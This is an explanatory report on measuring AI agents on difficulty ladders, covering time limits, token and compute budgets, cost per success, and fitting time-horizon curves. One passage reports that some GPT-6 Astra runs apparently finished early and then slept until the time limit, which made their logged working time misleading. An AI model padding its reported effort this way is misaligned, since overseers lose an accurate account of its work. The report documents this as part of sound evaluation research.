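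The fit also doesn't show that the theory is right. Three other S-shaped curves fit EdgeBench's data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line in the logarithm of time did much worse, at 0.717. The data therefore show clearly that progress slows down, but not which S-curve it follows, as *EdgeBench* acknowledges. The choice of curve matters little at 12 hours, but it could matter a lot for predicting what the same agent would reach in a month.

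The curve is also smooth only in averages. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the first detected gravitational-wave signal from raw detector data. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score stayed at about 52 for a while, then rose to nearly 60 between hours 4 and 5, when the agent calibrated its model of the two orbiting objects. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the first four hours. So a ladder's builder can't stop a run on a single high rung after three hours and extrapolate the rest.

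An average score can also rise because of gains by a shrinking group of models. In the ten categories that Zheng and colleagues studied, the mean score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the first and last intervals they compared, but the share of models that made any progress on a typical task fell from 83 to 48 percent.

GPT-5.4's scores, which form one of the five EdgeBench curves, drifted away from the forecast. The model also suffered far more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. *EdgeBench* suggests the interruptions as a possible cause and treats them as a legitimate part of the test because customers would face them too. That is reasonable for choosing which service to buy, but interruptions introduce error when the aim is to measure what the model can do.

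### The claim that learning speed doubles every three months

EdgeBench also compared models released since September 2025 on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. It defined learning speed as the average number of points a model gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5, released 221 days later, which means it doubled about every 74 days. A line through the two leading models at each date gives a longer doubling time of about three months.

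The increase is large enough that some of it must be real, and the team found that later models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. But the two hours are wall-clock hours, so the score also depends on the speed of the company's servers. In the worked example above, if the whole run went twice as fast, $t_{\text{mid}}$ would fall from two hours to one, and the score after two hours would rise from 30 to 40 with no change in the model's judgment. Similar first scores don't fully rule out the effect of prior knowledge, since a model may know things that help only after the first attempt.

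The three-month figure also can't be compared with METR's doubling time of 131 days, because METR measures how long humans take on tasks that agents can do, while EdgeBench measures points gained per two hours on a fixed set of tasks. A model could double its learning speed without becoming able to finish any task it couldn't finish before.

### One long run or several short ones

A longer run gives an agent more chances to get lucky, so a rising score doesn't prove that the agent is using what it has learned. EdgeBench tested this with Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1, so the agent evidently benefited from its earlier work.

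Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, found the same when they split the time into only two runs. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. On five of the tasks, they compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, keeping whichever half-length run did better on the example cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. It was ahead on three tasks and tied on the other two.

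Long runs stop paying off eventually. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compare agents with a simple benchmark, which is to make many independent attempts and keep the best. If Anna makes $n$ attempts and Ben makes $m$ attempts of the same quality, the best of all $n + m$ is equally likely to be any of them, so Anna wins with probability

$\dfrac{n}{n + m}$

Her odds are $n$ to $m$. On the Elo scale used in chess ratings, ten-to-one odds correspond to a 400-point gap, so ten times as many attempts should always gain 400 points. Agents working in one continuous session often gained faster than this at first and then more slowly. With the same total token budget on a shape-packing puzzle, three medium-length sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. Those gaps correspond to winning about 82 and 89 percent of comparisons.

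Agents may build on their earlier work for a while and then get stuck in one approach, which would reconcile these findings. When they get stuck differs between tasks, and we can't determine it from EdgeBench's comparison with two-hour restarts. If an agent stalls on a high rung, evaluators should therefore try a few fresh runs before concluding that more time won't help.

### The winner depends on the time allowed

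On RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts, according to Cole and colleagues. Testing every agent with the same time limit, whether 30 minutes or two hours, would have favoured some agents over others.

In *OWE-Bench*, the order of two leading models reverses as the time limit increases. Cole and colleagues ran six models with limits from 1/128 of the normal time to the full time. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one eighth. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit.

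A time limit can affect an agent's score even if no run reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the aircraft design. It scored 14.3 points higher when told eight, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus seems to plan its work early to fit the stated limit. GLM-5.3 worked for the same amount of time and scored the same whether its stated limit was eight hours or sixteen.

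*AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored finished runs as if they had had a shorter time limit, counting any answer that came too late as a failure. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and test, some shorter limit kept at least 99 percent of the original accuracy. Rescoring lets evaluators check whether the extra hours add anything without having to run the agent again. But it can't show what an agent like Opus 5.5 would have done if it had known about the shorter limit from the start.

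A time limit that is too short can make a slow agent look incapable. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that more than half of the failed runs on the new version had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with the Codex scaffold than with the Terminus-2 scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when they extended the limit to as much as 32 times the original, which shows that Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower.

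People can overtake agents when given enough time. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 for up to 72 hours on a past programming contest and compared their results with the original contestants' submissions. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while the top ten people kept improving for days and passed them. Two weaknesses bias the comparison in opposite directions. The human clock ran from a contestant's first submission and included nights, so the people probably worked far fewer hours than the chart shows. Liu and colleagues also selected the human group for its success, which gave it an advantage over the agents.

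### What makes an elapsed hour longer or shorter

Faster model servers shorten a run, but how much depends on how the agent spends its time. Suppose a 12-hour run consists of five hours of model output, six hours of waiting for simulations and one hour in a queue. Doubling the speed of the servers would save 2.5 hours, about a fifth of the run, while doubling the speed of the simulations would save three. In *OWE-Bench*, the two Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish when the time limit was long. The two GPT models more often ran commands in the background and kept working.

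Rate limits and outages add time in which the agent can do nothing. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test in which agents build climate models, gives each run six hours of "eligible time" and pauses the clock during some of these interruptions. The clock pauses if the model's provider reports a used-up quota and says when it will reset, or if the service briefly fails. A rate-limit error with no stated reset time doesn't pause the clock. To prevent abuse, the pauses can't exceed six hours in total, and the whole run can't exceed 18 hours.

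An agent can also waste time on its own. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to each task to work for a set period, then compared that period with the actual running time. Claude Fable 5.1 typically missed by a factor of 2.9, running too long on short requests and stopping early on long ones. GPT-6 Astra missed by a factor of 1.2. However, in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that they reviewed and could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up, so the running times of those runs overstate how long it worked.

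Evaluators may also misunderstand what a time limit applies to. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage a changing workload, describes a four-hour budget for one of its settings, but the limit actually applied to a single request to the software that hosts the agent. All 15 of the heaviest runs in that setting stopped within five seconds of reaching four hours, and none reached the separate 12-hour limit on the agent's working time.

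### What to log and which clock to headline

The timer should run outside the agent's container, as in *AgentTime*, so that the agent can check the time but can't alter the record. For each run, the evaluator should log:

- the start and end times, and what ended the run (the agent, a named limit, a crash or a person);
- the limit that the agent was told about, and any other limits in force;
- the time of each submission and its score, so that others can draw the curve or rescore it with a shorter limit;
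- time spent on model output, running commands, queues, outages and deliberate sleeping, with overlapping activities marked so that nobody counts the same hour twice;
- the number of agents working at each moment, and each agent's own hours;
- processor time, with the unit, the hardware and whether it means reserved or busy time.

A record of an agent's hours should also include the tokens it used and what the run cost, since two agents can work for the same number of hours and use very different amounts of compute.

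Which measure of time a report should emphasize depends on the claim. For the size of the work, it should be human time, with a note on whether that time was measured or only estimated. For how soon a user gets a result, it should be wall-clock time, including queues and outages, reported with the number of agents. Summed agent time is better for comparing one agent with a team of ten. Processor time is the right measure when the agent's achievement is a faster program.

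Results from a difficulty ladder should give the rung first and the time second. A good result might read: "The agent, working alone, solved plants with 32 units in 14 of 24 runs, with a stated limit of eight hours and a median elapsed time of five hours." If the budget allows, the evaluator can repeat the rung with limits of two, four and 16 hours and plot success against the time limit. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends such curves, with the compute limits and hardware stated. These curves would have shown the crossover between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 that a single time limit hides.

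## Measuring compute: tokens, money and experiments

In the same eight hours, one agent might write 200,000 tokens and run three simulations, while another writes five million tokens and runs a thousand simulations. Comparing their scores means little without knowing how much compute each could use.

An agent uses two kinds of compute. Inference compute runs the model, and evaluators usually count it in tokens. Experiment compute runs the programs the agent launches, such as simulations and training jobs, and evaluators usually count it in CPU or GPU hours.

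### How scores change with the token budget

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that most models stopped improving far below their token limits, so the size of a large enough budget seemed to matter little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that this no longer holds for newer models on many tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) recommends plotting success against tokens used as a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

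In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five tests with the same scaffold. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model made ten runs per task, and in five of them the scaffold told it whether each answer was right. The agents could submit answers repeatedly, and a run succeeded if any answer was correct. They also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

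Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on two software tests, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues also measured the gain from exceeding the largest budget evaluators typically use. The last column of the table shows each gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

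| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

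McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above typical levels would improve scores on the two software tests only slightly. For Terminal-Bench, that conclusion depends on the small increase they tested, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. Scores rose 1.3 points over that range, a rate of about nine points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is not far below the rate on FrontierMath. The range is too short to estimate the rate precisely, but all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The conclusion is better supported for SWE-Bench Pro, where the curve had almost flattened.

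HealthBench is the clearest evidence that more tokens don't always help, since all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code. In HealthBench, the model has no tools and little to check its medical advice against. Models have no tools in Humanity's Last Exam either, but repeated attempts added 25 points when the scaffold indicated whether an answer was right, and only nine when it didn't.

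### Why a fixed limit fails the longest tasks first

Suppose an agent needs one million tokens for each hour that a task takes a person. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it has enough for a two-hour task but will run out partway through a four-hour one, however capable it is. The limit therefore makes the upper rungs of a ladder look impossible without affecting the lower ones.

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's tests, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. About 8 percent of AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens.

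The token limit also greatly affects time horizons. On the shorter cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated that the best models had an 80 percent time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI analysis.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the token budget also changed the apparent rate of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

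A larger budget can also make a ladder too easy. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure capability, quotes a post in which AISI says that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. A builder who raises the budget may therefore have to add harder rungs.

### Do longer tasks need disproportionately more tokens?

AISI reports that the tokens needed for a task follow a power law,

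$\text{tokens} = c \times (\text{human time})^{\alpha}$

with an exponent $\alpha$ of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. But the same footnote says that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. Going from one thousand to one million tokens while human time grows 60-fold implies

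$\alpha = \dfrac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln 60} \approx 1.7$

The implied exponent between a one-hour task and a 40-hour week of work is about 1.9. If $\alpha$ were 1 and a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens, a one-hour task would take 300,000 tokens and a week-long task only 12 million. The two statements can agree only if "thousands" means about 400,000, which would be an unusual use of the word.

The exponent probably describes the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete each task, since the accompanying chart plots that number for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cybersecurity tasks. AISI says the analysis behind the exponent is forthcoming. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a different scaling law, in which the share of runs that succeed rises in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget. That law concerns how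 often agents succeed, not how many tokens a task of a given length needs.

An exponent based on the successes that used the fewest tokens may be too low. An agent can't succeed at a task that needs more tokens than the limit, so the long tasks among the successes are those that need unusually few tokens. Errors in the human times also tend to flatten a fitted line.

The rule of thumb, on the other hand, may include a lot of rereading. An agent normally rereads its whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 55,000 tokens in a run of 10 steps and about five million in a run of 100, or 92 times as many for ten times the steps. Rereading could therefore explain a steep rise between a minute and an hour. But the context window limits how much an agent can reread at each step, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, total tokens in a long run eventually grow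 in proportion to the number of steps. Rereading therefore can't explain an equally steep rise between an hour and a week.

The time horizons provide another check on the exponent. If only the token limit held agents back, an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0 would mean that 20 times as many tokens should lengthen the horizon by a factor of 20 to 72, but it lengthened by a factor of seven. Token use may rise more steeply with task length than the exponent suggests, and agents almost certainly also fail long tasks for other reasons. A ladder's builder should set budgets by measuring how token use grows on the ladder's own rungs, rather than relying on either of AISI's statements.

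### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can use a budget of ten million tokens for one long run or split it into ten runs of one million each. In the experiments with EdgeBench and OWE-Bench, longer runs did better, at least until the agent got stuck. McFadyen and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the full budget into ten runs gave a 61 percent chance that at least one would succeed, compared with 42 percent for a single long run. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting added less than three percentage points.

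Splitting a token budget across several short runs helps only if each run has enough tokens to finish the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs beat one once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 per run. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took a total of at least 23 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. High rungs on a ladder of engineering tasks are probably more like SWE-Bench Pro, since an agent has to build a lot before it can test anything.

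Counting an agent as successful if any of several runs succeeds can make it look much better than it is. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent runs ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$). That higher figure is useful only to someone who can reliably pick out a correct program from the ten, most of which will be wrong. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a faulty grader will pass an incorrect program.

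An agent's best run can score much higher than its average run. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 five research problems from published AI papers, with the papers' own methods removed, and scored its results as a fraction of the published ones. The average over three runs per problem was 0.39, while the best runs averaged 0.76. Only one of the 15 runs beat the existing methods the agent had been given. An evaluator who reports the best of three runs should also report the average, and count the compute used in all three.

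The same thing can happen within a single run. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, models working on HealthBench without feedback often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scoring the best answer hides the drop, although a user would probably receive the last one.

### The cost of experiments

METR (2026) ran six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Each agent had constant access to four machines with H100 GPUs, and experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. Counting only tokens would have left out most of the spending. METR thinks agents with a better scaffold would have wasted fewer experiments, so experiments could make up a smaller share of the cost in other setups.

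Experiments can also produce false progress, because training times vary by chance and an agent that runs many trials will sometimes get a lucky one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to improve on the starting program, but when METR measured their final programs again, neither was any faster than the original.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, holds the hardware fixed. Each of its 153 runs, spread across 18 models, used a machine with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The task was a different version of the speedrun, in which the agent tries to reduce the number of training steps a 124-million-parameter model needs. To claim a record, the agent had to train the model eight times with fixed random seeds and beat the target by a margin on average, which makes a lucky record very unlikely.

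The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 and so closed about 82 percent of the gap:

$\dfrac{3{,}290 - 2{,}726}{3{,}290 - 2{,}600} = \dfrac{564}{690} \approx 0.82$

A count of steps doesn't depend on how fast the GPUs are, which makes it easier to reproduce than a training time. But it doesn't include how long each step takes, so an agent could improve its score with a method that makes every step slower.

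Agents running on the same machine can still use different amounts of compute. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours if the machine was in use throughout. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps after 2.9 days, or about 560 GPU-hours. After 24 hours, when each had used 192 GPU-hours, Fable 5 was at 3,010 steps and Opus 5 at 3,045. Two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps at that point, so the 35-step gap is poor evidence that one model is better.

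Prime Intellect also compares the models' best runs at equal numbers of experiments and equal numbers of output tokens. Fable 5 and Opus 5 lead on every measure, so their advantage doesn't come only from using more compute. However, for most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising after about a day. If results follow a bell curve, a typical difference of 54 steps between runs means the best of three is about 40 steps ahead of the average. The cost should include the discarded runs, which also used GPUs.

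ResearchGym set much smaller limits, giving the GPT-5 agent one A100 GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. Garikaparthi and colleagues then continued the best run on each problem for up to another 12 hours and $10. Progress had typically levelled off after about nine hours, and the extension didn't improve the results because the agent spent most of it retrying things. In separate runs, they told the agent the main idea of the published method. It still did poorly, which suggests that its main difficulty was carrying out the research rather than thinking of what to try.

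Long research runs can still be useful. Fable 5 cut another 284 steps after its first day on Prime Intellect's task. The two projects differ in model, scaffold, task and hardware, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the difference. Still, a builder can't assume that the same run length will be useful for every agent.

### Why tokens and dollars are both imperfect units

The amount of work behind a million tokens varies. Models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Within one model, writing a token takes more computing resources than reading one, and rereading stored text takes the least. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) therefore counts an output token as two ordinary input tokens, and a cached token, which the model has already processed, as a tenth of an ordinary input token.

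The weights can reverse a comparison:

| | Cached input | New input | Output | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 million | 0.5 million | 0.1 million | 4.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agent B | 0.2 million | 0.4 million | 0.5 million | 1.1 million | 1.42 million |

Agent A used about four times as many tokens as Agent B by the plain count, but fewer by the weighted count. Liu and colleagues count cached tokens in full, so their limit of 100 million tokens per task can't be compared directly with the limit of five million in *Agent in a Bottle*.

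Tokens, GPU time and human labour can be combined in one figure by converting each to money. METR did this to compare agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, estimating very roughly that each 1 percent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. Based on that estimate, agents were better value than people only below a budget limit somewhere between zero and $3,000.

If a model provider halves its token prices, a fixed dollar limit buys the agent twice as many tokens, and the agent's score may rise although the model is the same. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calculates costs from the prices on the day of each run, and finds that cost and token use have different relationships with accuracy. An evaluator should publish the number of tokens of each type, the GPU hours and the prices used, so that others can recalculate the cost later. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that ResearchGym's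 $10 limit bought about 40 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens, which makes the limit easier to interpret.

### Cost per success

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the security company Irregular, recommends reporting cost per success. This is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 on average and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost per success is $40.

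Suppose an evaluator makes 20 runs on one rung, at $1 per million tokens. One run succeeds after one million tokens, five after three million, six after ten million and one after 40 million. The other seven never succeed. Each run stops when it succeeds or reaches the limit.

| Token limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 4 million | 6 | $72 | $12 |
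| 16 million | 12 | $204 | $17 |
| 64 million | 13 | $564 | $43 |

For example, with a limit of four million tokens, the first success costs $1, the next five cost $15 in total, and the 14 failures cost $56 in total. As the limit rises, the cost per success falls at first because very short runs nearly always fail, then rises because runs that will never succeed keep using tokens.

AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success to measure capability without overspending. This is good advice for a user who wants cheap results and can retry, but it is less suitable for a ladder. In the example, the cost per success is lowest at a limit of four million tokens, where the agent succeeds in 30 percent of runs. At 16 million it succeeds in 60 percent, so an evaluator who required a success rate of at least half would pass the agent at 16 million tokens but fail it at four million.

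Experiment costs can also change which token limit gives the lowest cost per success. If every run in the example needed an extra $10 of machine time for setup and final checks, the cost per success would be $45 with the four-million-token limit and $34 with the 16-million-token limit. The longer runs would then be cheaper per success as well as more reliable.

Large token budgets are often affordable for a single run. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive when they need many runs. Jorgensen and colleagues analyse one evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks, which would cost $5,350 per model at $10 per run. A single run can also be expensive, and the most expensive MirrorCode run cost about half that amount.

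### Setting a budget for each rung

Short runs can help with planning. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs limited to one million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs can't replace full-length runs on the high rungs.

A builder can set the budget in four steps:

1. Run the agent on the lower rungs and record how many tokens each successful run used before it first passed. If the median is one million for plants with 8 units and 2.5 million for plants with 16, a reasonable guess for 32 units is about 6 million.
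2. Set the limit at about ten times that guess, or 60 million tokens, to leave room for slow successes. Set a separate limit on experiment compute in the same way, and tell the agent both limits.
3. Compare the number of successes at half the token limit with the number at the full limit. If any run succeeded in the second half, double the limit and continue the unfinished runs. Stop when a doubling adds no successes.
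4. Make a few new runs with the final limit stated from the start, because an agent may plan differently when it knows it has more to spend.

The third step simplifies a test by McFadyen and colleagues. They treat a curve as flat if its slope at the limit is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. That change is too small to measure on a rung with 24 runs, where one success is worth about four points. A doubling that adds no successes is also weak evidence of a flat curve when only a few runs are unfinished.

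An evaluator should start by checking how each failed run ended to tell whether the agent ran out of budget or couldn't do the task. When McFadyen and colleagues gave agents feedback, 39 percent of failed runs on Terminal-Bench used all their tokens, compared with 1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. The other failed runs stopped because the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. A larger budget is therefore much more likely to help on Terminal-Bench.

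An agent that reaches the limit may have been repeating itself for hours, so the evaluator should count a failure as "ran out" only if the hidden score was still improving near the limit or the run succeeds when continued. A failure should count as "could not" only if the agent made no progress while it still had plenty of tokens and experiment compute, and both a longer budget and several fresh runs also failed. That label applies only to the model and scaffold tested. Any other failure is undecided, and if many runs on a rung are undecided, the evaluator should report the rung's success rate as a lower bound.

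## Turning results into a capability estimate and a trend

After deciding which runs passed, the evaluator has a table of each agent's successes and failures on every rung. To compare agents or track progress over time, the evaluator has to reduce each table to one number. The most obvious candidate, the highest rung the agent has cleared, depends heavily on how many times the agent tried.

### Why the highest rung keeps rising

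Suppose an agent passes 50 percent of its runs on tasks that take a person 8 hours, 20 percent at 32 hours, 6 percent at 128 hours and 1.5 percent at 512 hours. The table shows its chance of passing at least once on the three higher rungs.

| Runs per rung | 32 hours | 128 hours | 512 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 83% | 38% | 12% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 77% | 31% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 79% |

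With one run per rung, the evaluator would most likely report 8 hours or less. With 100 runs per rung, the same agent would probably reach 512 hours. The evaluator can therefore report a higher rung by doing more runs, without improving the agent.

Requiring the agent to pass at least half of its runs on a rung solves this problem only if there are enough runs. With two runs per rung, the agent needs only one pass, and this agent would clear the 32-hour rung 36 percent of the time. With 24 runs, it would do so about once in a thousand tries. The rule also discards information, because 11 passes out of 24 count the same as none.

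### Fitting a curve

A fitted estimate uses the results from all the rungs at once. METR's model assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$

Here $t$ is the human time of the task, $h$ is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$\dfrac{p}{1-p} = \left(\dfrac{h}{t}\right)^b$

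The success rates in the example above come from this formula with $h = 8$ hours and $b = 1$. At 2 hours the odds of success are 8/2, or four to one, which is 80 percent. At 32 hours they are one to four, or 20 percent. The agent's 80 percent time horizon is therefore 2 hours. In general it is

$h_{80} = h \left(\dfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/b}$

If $b$ were 2, the 80 percent horizon would be 4 hours, and if $b$ were 0.5, it would be 30 minutes. Two agents with the same 50 percent horizon can thus differ greatly in the length of task they complete reliably. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported 80 percent horizons roughly a fifth as long as the 50 percent ones, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.86.

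As in item response theory, a computer finds the values of $h$ and $b$ that make the observed results most probable. The same method works on a growing-size ladder, with size in place of human time. In the chemical plant example, the agent passed 75 percent of the plants with 8 units, 50 percent of those with 16 and 25 percent of those with 32. A curve with $h = 16$ units and $b \approx 1.6$ goes through all three points. It gives an 80 percent horizon of about 6.7 units and predicts a 10 percent success rate at 64 units, which is compatible with the eight failures there.

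More runs steadily push up the highest rung cleared, but they make the estimate of $h$ more precise without steadily raising it. However, estimating $h$ requires assuming a shape for the curve. This assumption matters little when the agent's results cover both sides of $h$, but a great deal when they don't.

### Why tasks count for more than runs

An agent's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50 percent, even when the task is as long as the agent's 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

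Repeated runs on one task therefore tend to have the same outcome. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the fitted curves predict, this would have happened in about 60 percent of the sets.

An evaluator who treats repeated runs as independent results will be far too confident. Suppose an agent makes six runs on each of eight plants, and always passes four of the plants and always fails the other four. The standard error of its pass rate is $\sqrt{0.25/8}$, or 18 percentage points. Treating all 48 runs as independent would give $\sqrt{0.25/48}$, or 7 points.

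The usual way to get confidence intervals is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing results and refits the curve to each. METR draws in three stages because its tasks come in about 80 families of similar tasks. It draws families with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. The middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval. METR also gives each task in a family of $n$ tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the fit.

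A builder can estimate in advance how many tasks are enough. Suppose each rung is twice as large as the one before, the rungs extend well above and below $h$, and repeated runs always agree. With $k$ tasks per rung and a known $b$, the standard error of $h$, measured in doublings, is roughly

$\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{k\, b \ln 2}}$

For eight plants per rung and $b = 1.6$, the error is about a third of a doubling, or a factor of 1.26. Halving it would take 32 plants per rung. METR runs each task six times, but a builder with a small budget should usually run each task two or three times and spend the rest of the budget on new tasks.

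### Stopping early to save money

Rungs far from an agent's horizon add little to the estimate. METR found that dropping its set of 66 short tasks changed the time horizons by less than 10 percent. An evaluator can therefore start near the previous agent's horizon and then move to easier and harder rungs. On the way down, the evaluator can reasonably stop once the agent passes every task on a rung, apart from a few runs at the bottom of the ladder to check that the pipeline works. On the way up, the evaluator might stop after two rungs in a row with no passes. With eight tasks per rung, the agent with an 8-hour horizon has about a 7 percent chance of failing every task at both 32 and 64 hours. This rule will therefore sometimes miss a success higher up, but it will seldom change the estimate much.

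The evaluator should leave the untested rungs out of the fit. Entering them as failures would add data that nobody collected and make the curve too steep.

Stopping at the first success is more dangerous because it inflates the success rate. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing on each run, and the evaluator makes up to four runs per task but stops as soon as one passes. A task passed on the first run gets a success rate of 100 percent, one passed on the second gets 50 percent, and so on. Averaged over many such tasks, the reported success rate is 68 percent. Dividing total passes by total runs would still give 50 percent, but METR's fit uses each task's success rate regardless of how many runs it had, so the error would carry over into the fit.

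Even a rule for adding runs that looks neutral can bias the measured pass rate. If the evaluator makes two runs per task and adds four more only when the first two disagree, an agent that passes 20 percent of its runs will average about 14 percent across tasks, because most of its tasks stop at zero out of two. It is safer to decide on extra runs for a whole rung, give every task on it the same number, and write the rule down before the first run.

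### Near the top of the ladder

These methods work less well once an agent passes most of the tasks. In February 2026, METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so there were too few failures to set a tight upper limit.

When there are few failures on long tasks, the estimate also depends on details of the fitting method. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake with regularisation, a penalty added to a fit to keep its parameters from becoming extreme. METR's penalty grew with $b^2$, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to just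 under 12 hours, and Cotra gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

Later that month, Alexander Barry examined other modelling choices in a note for METR. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones.

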